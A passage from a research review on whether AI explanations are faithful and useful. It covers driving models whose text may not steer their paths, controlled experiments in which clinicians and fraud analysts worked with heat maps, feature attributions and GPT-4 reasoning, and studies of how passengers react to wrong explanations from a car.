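A company that checked only whether the text matched the driving would have chosen ORION. Foutter and colleagues also show formally that this check is not enough. A model whose text determines its path must be consistent, but a consistent model may still compute its path without relying on the text. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to score whether a driving model's text fits the scene, whether its steps follow from each other and whether the path fits the text. A driving model trained with these scores was 1.6 times as responsive to artificial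 edits to scenes as a leading model. That result is more convincing than its improved consistency score because it comes from an intervention.

### When following the text causes a crash

Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles on the simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text that described a clear road and accelerating. With its own text, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When the obstacle was a car filling the lane, the false text had no effect. The model apparently followed the images over the text only when the obstacle was large and obvious.

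The text can explain the path only if it affects the path, but then a mistake in the text can also cause a crash. The false text would not have changed ORION's path, but an investigator could not have used ORION's explanations to find the cause of a crash. The same trade-off applies to MedGemma, which gave wrong answers based on edited findings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for invented objects before it reaches the path decoder, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety.

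These results may not hold on real roads. Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, so CARLA's simulated images differed from their training data. The models probably interpreted those images less accurately and relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as upper limits, though they expect effects in the same direction on real images. The true effects could be quite small. Four trials for each obstacle are also too few to estimate a crash rate. The ORION finding is more reliable because its developers trained it on data from CARLA.

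### Unfaithful text as an alarm

A model's written reasons can be useful even if they don't determine the car's path. In *Lost in Fog*, Nvidia employees Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, then repeated each scene with eight disturbances: four levels of camera noise, two of fog, and images that were too dark or too bright. They fixed the random seed so that chance could not alter the text, as it had for Mayumu and colleagues.

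The text changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. The disturbed path differed from the original by an average of 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same and 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when it changed. Each figure combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path into one number, so it is not the car's distance off course. If the gaps were equal at every point, each would be about 0.5 metres when the text stayed the same and 2.7 metres when it changed.

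Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the text as an alarm and any combined difference above 5 metres as unsafe. The alarm caught 65% of the unsafe cases and went off in 10% of the safe ones. When it went off, the path was unsafe 83% of the time. As camera noise went from mild to severe, the share of unsafe cases it caught fell from 79% to 63%, and the share of safe cases with false alarms rose from 4% to 27%.

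The alarm doesn't require faithful text, because the text and the path may both go wrong when the images they depend on are damaged. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as a correlation. The alarm missed about a third of the unsafe cases, in which the path changed considerably but the explanation stayed exactly the same. The model also wrote that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were badly degraded.

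A car on the road can't use the alarm in this form because it has no clean copy of a foggy image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the text from one moment to the next, or training a small model to predict from the text alone when the path is likely to be wrong. They haven't tested either idea. Comparing successive texts would also require controlling the randomness in the car's model, since a new random seed alone can change the text.

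## Experiments with clinicians

A model's explanations may help doctors make better decisions even if the explanations don't accurately reflect how the model works, and experiments with clinicians test this directly. In most of them, adding explanations to the model's advice helped little more than the advice alone. There is much less evidence on whether explanations keep clinicians from following wrong advice, and most of it is discouraging.

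### What an experiment has to compare

Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 75% of cases correctly, while doctors who see a model's diagnosis and a heat map get 85% right. The heat map may have contributed nothing, because the diagnosis alone might have raised the figure to 85%. To find out, researchers need an advice-only control, a group that sees the model's diagnosis without an explanation.

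Experiments with clinicians also need to include cases in which the model is wrong, because an explanation might simply make doctors follow the model more often. If the model is right in 90% of the test cases, following it more often raises doctors' average accuracy, so the explanation looks helpful even though doctors make more mistakes in the other 10%. Studies therefore need to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, but few do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

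### A deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues that included both an advice-only control and wrong advice. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

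On two cases without a model, they got 73% of these judgements right. They then saw six cases with a model's ratings, and a random half of them also saw heat maps. In three of the six cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows how far accuracy moved from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

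| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the full 11-point loss.

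This result is striking because the heat maps did highlight the irrelevant features that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer who saw bones highlighted in a hundred X-rays would probably become suspicious. Each clinician saw only three cases from a biased model, and had to recognise the highlighted feature and then work out why a model might misuse it. Heat maps could therefore be useful for auditing a model even if they do little to protect clinicians from its errors during diagnosis.

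### Small gains over advice alone

In an experiment by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, then 87.7%, then 88.5%. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant and amounts to about seven of the 875 readings. Without the prediction-only stage, the total gain of six points could have been mistaken for evidence that heat maps help. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse.

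Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw an explanation with the network's diagnosis. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 photographs each. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw only the network's diagnosis. In the second, they also saw the features behind it, described in dermatologists' own terms, with the relevant areas outlined. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

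Each dermatologist judged 16 photographs, so that difference amounts to less than half a photograph each. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Most took part online. The 25 who came in person improved by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, at least two weeks after the first, with the same photographs in the same sequence. Practice or extra effort could have produced some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first reading may have influenced the second, but they cite radiology studies that found doctors are bad at recognising images they have seen before. They could have removed most of the doubt by showing half the group the explanations first.

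Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When the dermatologists disagreed with the network, they rested their eyes on an average of 19.6 points in a photograph, compared with 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, which gave them more to look at, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. There was no significant difference between the phases on photographs that the network had got wrong.

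### Why persuading and protecting can conflict

A team based at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 American physicians. About three quarters were still in specialist training, and 132 were radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they believed was an AI assistant. Radiologists had in fact prepared the advice and the explanations, and had deliberately made the advice wrong in two cases.

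Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the system had found the two similar. These are the shares of cases they diagnosed correctly:

| Advice | Box around the area | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes were clearly better than the other explanation when the advice was right. They were slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Because every physician saw one of the two explanations, the experiment can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

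Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance on the advice without checking it. They suggest it may explain why the boxes improved accuracy, but warn that it could make overreliance worse. The physicians seem not to have noticed the effect, since they did not rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful.

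If the differences in the table are taken at face value, and p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, then switching from examples to boxes changes overall accuracy by

change = 7.5p − 2.5(1 − p) percentage points

With p at 0.75, as in the experiment, the boxes are five points ahead, and they stay ahead unless the advice is wrong more than 75% of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the boxes for any model worth buying. It would not see that the gain came from some patients and the loss from others, if the loss is real.

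An explanation gives the doctor one more reason to believe a diagnosis, so it protects against a wrong one only if it looks different when the diagnosis is wrong and the doctor notices. A box drawn on an X-ray often looks equally sensible whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. One X-ray in the experiment showed a collapsed left lung. Some physicians received the correct diagnosis as advice and others were told it was pneumonia in the lower part of the same lung, both with a box. With the correct advice, 74 of 77 physicians got the diagnosis right, compared with 4 of 19 with the wrong advice.

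Doctors may not study an AI's explanation more closely when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put physicians in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, patient records and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians had to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

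But persuasion can help, because some doctors ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience each assessed 24 images of skin marks. They could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice, which came without explanations. They accepted correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it would have fixed a mistake, and kept their own correct answer in 487 of the 569 cases where wrong advice contradicted it.

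The advice therefore corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions. This matches the improvement of about 1% that Küper and colleagues report. An explanation that only made these dermatologists follow the AI more often might well have helped them. The young physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment, by contrast, followed the AI too often, and when its advice was wrong they got about three quarters of the cases wrong.

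### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, which is closer to their real work.

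A control group worked without AI. The other three groups got help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One saw a single diagnosis with little or no justification, another saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected.

| What the radiologists saw | Group size | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
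|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the gain for reasoning was significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw one diagnosis, or about one and a half more cases out of 20. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

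Part of that advantage probably came from GPT-4's answers being better, rather than from reading its reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One case can move a group's average by up to five percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the radiologists shown the reasoning got 94.0% right, those shown the list 95.8%, those shown one diagnosis 89.6% and the control group 77.6%. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect. But the percentages suggest that only eight cases were left, and GPT-4 was presumably right in most of them, so this check is too weak to show that the reasoning was useless. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that it removes the cases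 where the form of the advice mattered most. When they kept all 20 cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the radiologists shown the reasoning still did best.

They did not completely rule out chance differences between the groups either. After they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar factors, the advantage over a single diagnosis fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

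Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning worked because it let radiologists check GPT-4 and override its mistakes. Their data support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far too readily. Spitzer's team suggests that a list of named options makes it harder to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (about 30% of the time) as with a single diagnosis alone (25 to 31%).

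GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. Radiologists followed it in 94.0% of those cases, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. This is further evidence that they weren't checking closely, because if they had tested each step, they should have followed GPT-4 less often when its reasoning was faulty.

A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow its correct answers more often would raise their accuracy. Tests of other models have found that written reasoning can omit the factors that determined the answer. Such reasoning could still help radiologists by leading them to accept correct answers, but it would not reliably warn them when an answer was wrong.

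The results were broadly similar for general radiologists and specialists. The radiologists rated the three kinds of help as about equally useful, so a hospital could not have found the best one by asking them.

### Inexperienced doctors and faulty explanations

Less experienced doctors may gain more from explanations because they have more to learn from them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which explanations helped the less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

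He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found the same pattern in a small experiment on treatment. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They did this without AI, then with a network's recommended dose, then with the dose and the ten factors that had most influenced it. The researchers compared each choice with the dose that a panel of specialists had recommended:

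| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full package was significantly better than no help, but adding the explanation did not reduce the error significantly more than the recommended dose alone. The four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the full package, while the accuracy of the four senior ones barely changed. Both groups became more confident.

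Other experiments don't show such a neat pattern. Chanda and colleagues found no link between a dermatologist's years of experience and the benefit from explanations, although in an earlier study by the same group, people who used skin microscopes most had gained more. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, when the advice was right, boxes had an advantage over examples for non-radiologists only if the system displayed high confidence, and for radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. Experience does affect how much doctors rely on AI. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied on it less, which protects them from bad advice but also means they benefit less from good advice.

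He and colleagues then tested the effect of wrong explanations. In ten cases they kept the network's dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that factors were shown with the influences of other factors. On a measure that combines accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, with junior clinicians particularly affected.

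These clinicians must have been reading the explanations, or shuffling them would have made no difference. That seems to conflict with the finding that radiologists followed correct diagnoses despite faulty reasoning. The errors may have been easier to see in the insulin study, because doctors know that high blood sugar shouldn't call for less insulin. The experiment was also tiny, but it shows that a bad explanation can undermine good advice.

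He and colleagues made their good explanations by having doctors review early versions, then adding rules to the explanation method so that its output would agree with medical knowledge. One rule discourages explanations in which a fall in blood sugar leads to more insulin. These rules made the explanations more plausible and probably more pleasant to use. But if the network had actually learned this incorrect relationship, the rule would help hide the mistake from the doctor.

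### What 51 studies add up to

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers research on medical images up to November 2025. Its 51 studies had a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of them as having a low risk of bias. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. They admit this rule is somewhat arbitrary, but a result from six or seven doctors is still weak evidence.

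Studies found benefits more often in clinicians' usefulness ratings and trust than in their decisions or in safety. Clinicians found the explanations practically useful in 20 of the 22 studies that measured this. Trust rose in 24 of 33 studies, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Of the six studies that explicitly tested safety, only two found a benefit and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even when the researchers had chosen examples it got wrong.

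Heat maps and other feature attributions were by far the most common explanations, appearing in 37 studies. Clinicians in surveys often liked them, but the better experiments rarely found that they improved diagnosis. In one experiment with 28 clinicians, the researchers added more and more detail to a model's advice on breast cancer, including maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy was higher with the simplest version. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment outside their main review in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added.

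Ud Din and colleagues think that explanations based on examples are more promising. These include similar past cases and counterfactual images like those in the skin-cancer audit. In one of the two studies with a safety benefit, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved both their accuracy and the match between their trust and the system's reliability. The idea behind these studies is sensible, since a doctor who has to weigh two sides can't accept the system's answer without thinking about it.

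It is too early to tell hospitals to replace heat maps with examples, though. The strongest study in this group had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and it measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction. The two safety studies were small. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, participants did worse with a typical example than with a box when the advice was right. A single picture that supports the diagnosis may not lead a doctor to compare alternatives as evidence for and against it does.

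Explanations built from medical concepts also did well in the few studies that tried them. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations improved diagnosis, and clinicians can misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In a test on six kinds of AI output, 27 eye doctors often understood less than they thought.

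### From written cases to hospital practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases with an image. Vignettes let researchers give many doctors the same patient and control when the model is wrong, but they change the conditions under which a doctor decides whether to trust the model.

AI errors are more common in these experiments than they might be in a clinic. The biased model in the Michigan experiment supplied half of the AI ratings, and the Johns Hopkins team made a quarter of the advice wrong. A doctor using a good commercial system might meet a serious error once in fifty patients, and may by then have stopped looking at the explanations. The mix of patients also differs. Half of the skin marks in Chanda and colleagues' test were melanomas, whereas most of those a dermatologist sees are clearly harmless. An explanation that makes doctors more alert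 to melanoma would look good in the test but might cause many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

Vignettes could also make explanations look worse than they are. A doctor who works with the same model every day might learn after some months that it tends to be wrong when the map highlights the bones. The clinicians in Michigan had three cases to learn this from. None of the 51 studies in the review followed clinicians over time, so nobody knows whether they would learn to use the explanations or to ignore them.

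Kraft and colleagues tested a task closer to real clinical work. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings, a slow job on which experts often disagree. They worked alone, with a network's marks, or with those marks and an explanation. They received the help either at the start or, as a check, after finishing their own marking. When they received it as a check, their marks were about 30% better with explanations than without.

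This fits the idea that explanations work best when the doctor has already formed an opinion to compare them with. But the explanation included the network's confidence and its threshold for marking a disturbance as well as feature attributions, and any of these could have produced the effect. The explanations and the late check also took more time, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start.

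Only four of the 51 studies in the review tested explanations with real or nearly real patients as part of clinical work, and two of them had conflicting results. In one, 45 physicians in an emergency department received a network's reading of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, with Grad-CAM heat maps. The network was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In the other, doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound significantly better when they used a system that explained its results in real time. The emergency physicians had symptoms, blood tests and the patient in front of them, so they may have needed the network less than a doctor with one image and 55 words of text.

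## Experiments with fraud analysts and with people in cars

Fraud analysts, like emergency physicians, have plenty of information besides the model's output. In experiments, explanations have not made analysts' decisions more accurate, though they have often made the analysts more confident. There is clear evidence that wrong explanations make people in cars feel less safe, but much less evidence that good ones help drivers take over in time.

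### The review queue

Analysts see only a small share of payments. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large online retailer screens payments. A model gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between and a few others that are selected under the retailer's own rules.

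The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the device and its location, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

The queue therefore consists mostly of payments the model is unsure about, and it is hard for an explanation to help with those. A score of 990 might rest on one glaring fact, but a score of 560 probably means that some facts suggest fraud and others don't, and listing them won't settle whether the payment is fraudulent.

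### Three analysts and a half-fraudulent sample

Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations on this queue in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The test used three professional analysts and the retailer's working model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The analysts judged past payments in three stages. In the first they saw only the payment's details. The second added the model's score, and the third added the six facts that had influenced the score most. Facts that raised the score appeared in red, and those that lowered it appeared in green.

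The explanations came from three methods: LIME; a version of SHAP for decision trees; and TreeInterpreter, which tracks how the prediction changes at each branch of a tree.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 seconds |
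| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 seconds |

The score seemed to make the analysts less accurate, and the explanations seemed to reverse most of that loss. Jesus and colleagues reported that this improvement was not statistically significant, though Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The fall from 62% to 51% was itself significant only by a lenient standard, which accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. No explanation made the analysts as accurate as they had been with the details alone.

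The sample was also artificial, because Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the analysts' real queue. When they saw the score, the analysts approved more than three quarters of the payments. That would be reasonable in their real queue, but it guarantees many mistakes when half the payments are fraudulent. An accuracy of 51% is therefore a poor measure of how well they do their job.

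The explanation methods also disagreed considerably in the experiment, which matters whatever the mix of payments. Only 53% of the facts SHAP listed for a payment also appeared in TreeInterpreter's list. For LIME and TreeInterpreter, the overlap was 23.5%. If the analyst passed these reasons on, a customer could hear quite different ones for the same blocked payment, depending on the retailer's software.

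LIME also listed the same fact for 89.7% of payments, so that fact could do little to help distinguish fraud from honest purchases. The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly.

A short list of facts may not suit the most common decision, which is to clear a legitimate payment. The analyst has to check that nothing is wrong, and six highlighted facts don't establish that. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) measured how well these three methods picked out the facts that analysts consider important. The match was closer for fraudulent payments than for legitimate ones, because analysts who find no sign of fraud consider all the facts about equally important.

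### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same model, using payments the analysts had not seen. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments for each kind of information.

The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If analysts did equally well with these, the content of the real explanations could not be helping them.

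Instead of relying on accuracy, they estimated how much money the retailer would lose through mistakes. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues give in a 2023 preprint of the study, the formula is

loss = [0.8 × (value of legitimate payments declined) + 3 × (value of frauds approved)] / [4 × (value of all legitimate payments)]

The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). The 3 for approving a fraudulent order covers the refund, the lost goods, penalties from card processors and the further fraud that lax shops attract. The 4 is the payment plus the customer's future purchases. So declining an honest $100 order costs the retailer $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

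By these figures, an analyst should decline a payment once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%, because 3 × 0.21 roughly equals 0.8 × 0.79. The sensible default is therefore to approve payments in the real queue, where the average chance of fraud is 15%. The higher rate in the 2021 sample, 50%, reversed that default.

| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior analyst |
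|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 29.9% | 1.6% |

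The score made the analysts much faster without costing the retailer more. Adding a real explanation did not significantly reduce the money lost, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

The share of frauds caught fell from 49% to 39% with explanations, but that could easily be chance. Each row has 500 payments, of which about 15%, or 75, are frauds, so the fall is a difference of seven or eight payments.

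This time the score raised accuracy, from 76.6% to 82.2%, whereas in 2021 it had lowered it. Both figures are below the 85% an analyst would have reached by approving everything. Such an analyst would have caught no fraud, which is a good reason to measure results in money rather than accuracy.

The analysts were more confident in their decisions when they saw real explanations, although the decisions did not improve. They gave their decision the top confidence rating 24% of the time with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. When the explanations were fake, the analysts noticed that they were poor and rated the information they had been given much lower, even though it still included the payment details and score. But they did not pass more of these cases to a senior analyst.

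Interviews suggest why the explanations made so little difference. One analyst stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. Another read and double-checked them all. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been on past payments, which is information none of the three methods provides. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that the model had picked up signals the analysts would have noticed anyway, in which case the explanations gave them no new information.

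The main weakness of both studies is that they depend on the same three analysts at one retailer. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the later results. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, and the others covered credit, income and the health of pregnant women. Each participant saw a score, a bar chart of the four most influential features and short, automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". For comparison, they saw some cases without an explanation.

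None of the eight versions of the Shapley value significantly improved accuracy. The most promising version raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 19%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of about a fifth to an increase of about three quarters. The professionals were not significantly more accurate than the other participants.

Confidence was somewhat higher with all eight versions, and significantly higher with three. Conditional filling had the largest effect, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. As in the earlier example of the foreign card, its numbers reflect which facts usually go together, so they may match how analysts think about fraud better than numbers that describe only the model. If so, they would reassure analysts whether or not the decision was right.

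Standard laboratory measures, including a deletion test like those used on heat maps, did not predict which explanations people found clear or reassuring. A bank therefore has to test separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether its analysts prefer it.

Some of the researchers in each of the three studies worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The company has little to gain from reporting that explanations don't help, so these results probably don't reflect wishful thinking.

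### From decision trees to deep networks

None of the models in these experiments was a deep network. The retailer used a random forest, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used logistic regression and LightGBM, another method based on decision trees. They used neural networks only to calculate the explanations.

Large payment companies have adopted deep networks. Stripe, which handles online payments for shops, dropped decision trees from its main fraud model in 2022. In 2024, Visa and Mastercard announced fraud products that use recurrent neural networks, which are suited to reading an account's payments in sequence. Stripe shows shops some of the facts behind a high score, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address. The analysts in the experiments received a similar list.

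The findings about people probably apply to deep networks too. An analyst who sees a score and a bar chart can't tell what kind of model produced them, so there is no obvious reason why a chart from a deep network would be less reassuring or quicker to read.

Explanations of a deep network could be better or worse than those of the random forest. Shapley values are usually only estimates for a deep network, unlike for decision trees. A network that reads a sequence of payments may also respond to a pattern that no single field contains, such as several tiny purchases followed by a large one, and a list of fields would miss it. But an explanation that showed the analyst this pattern might tell them something they had not already noticed, which the random forest's explanations apparently failed to do. Testing this would require an experiment with a deep network, the real fraud rate and a group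 that sees only the score.

### Reasons that reach the thief

An explanation shown to an analyst can help criminals only if someone passes it on. The risk begins when the shop or bank shares it with the person making the payment, who may be the thief.

Thieves already learn from the decisions alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues count this among the costs of approving a fraud, because criminals who discover lax checks bring more fraud to the site. A detailed reason would help them learn faster. Suppose a block depends on one of ten things a thief can change, such as the device, the amount or the delivery address. A thief who is told the reason is "new device" knows what to change. Without a reason, they may have to try the ten one by one, and the bank may cancel the card before they find the right one. LIME's explanations would be particularly unhelpful here because they list the same fact for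 nine payments in ten, so a few refusals would reveal it.

The danger of explaining a decision depends on the reason given. A thief who has only a stolen card number and doesn't know the owner's habits learns little from "This purchase is unlike your earlier ones", but the owner can easily check it. A bank could also withhold the details until the customer has proved their identity, for example in the bank's app. This wouldn't stop customers who commit fraud on their own accounts, or thieves who have also taken over the app, but it would let the bank explain more to most honest people.

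None of the three studies measured how much fraud detailed reasons would cause, so this remains unclear. Withholding the reasons from customers does not justify withholding them from analysts, who need to know what the model responded to if they are to overrule it.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

A passenger can often check a car's explanation by looking out of the window. If the car announces a cyclist but the passenger sees a pedestrian step off the kerb, they can spot the mistake without specialist training.

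Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, used this to test what wrong explanations do to people's opinion of a car. They showed 232 people, with an average age of 24, short videos of simulated driving online. Each participant watched nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, always safely and legally, and only the explanation on the dashboard and in the audio changed:

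- The correct version might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian.
- In the third, both were wrong, so the car might announce that it was merging right when it was braking.

| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
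| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All of these differences were highly significant. Errors that would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them reduced confidence in its driving by a further 0.45 points.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when it had not changed. But the lower ratings make sense if the words come from the system that drives. A car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist may overestimate how fast they will move, and good driving in a 20-second video doesn't rule out problems later. If the words come from a separate system, or have little connection to the path the car takes, lowering the rating is a mistake. Simulator tests of the driving model ORION found that the meaning of its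 text had almost no influence on its driving, so a passenger who heard ORION describe a red light as green would learn very little about whether the car was going to stop.

The researchers wrote the explanations in this experiment themselves, so the errors were not evidence about the car. The design probably exaggerated the effect, since people who watch the same scene three times can easily compare the versions. Nobody watched without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

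### Hiding the errors

If wrong details alarm passengers, a manufacturer could leave details out. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Transparency Paradox?* with 39 people in a virtual-reality car. Each took three rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the car's explanations used vague terms, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a lorry and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two, the explanations were specific, but one of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

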